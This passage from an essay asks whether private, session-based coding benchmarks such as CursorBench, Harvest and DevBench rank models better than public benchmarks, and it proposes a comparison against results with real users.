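No one has shown, with evidence outsiders can check, that any of the five benchmarks predicts developers' experience better than public benchmarks do. Cursor has published a chart comparing CursorBench with its live measures, but not the data behind it.

The other four benchmarks have not had a comparable test. Chi and colleagues' extension had also collected votes between pairs of models, but they compared EDIT-Bench only with other leaderboards. Jha and colleagues say Harvest can help Meta choose which model to deploy, but they don't report whether higher-scoring models later did better with Meta's developers. Lu and colleagues' reviewers confirmed that the tasks matched the original work, which makes the benchmark more realistic but doesn't show that its ranking is right. Microsoft has records of which completions users accept, but Kumarappan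 and colleagues don't compare them with DevBench scores.

Realistic tasks could also rank models much as ordinary ones do. Harvest's clearest result was that three leading models beat an older one and a smaller one, which a public benchmark would probably have found too. A session-based benchmark would show an advantage only if it correctly predicted users' preferences or finished work in cases where public benchmarks were wrong.

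Meta, Microsoft and Cursor could run that comparison, since they have session data and can test models on users. They would need to rank the same models by the private benchmark, by a public one and by results with users. The five models in Harvest would be too few, because even the ten in Copilot Arena left very wide margins of error.
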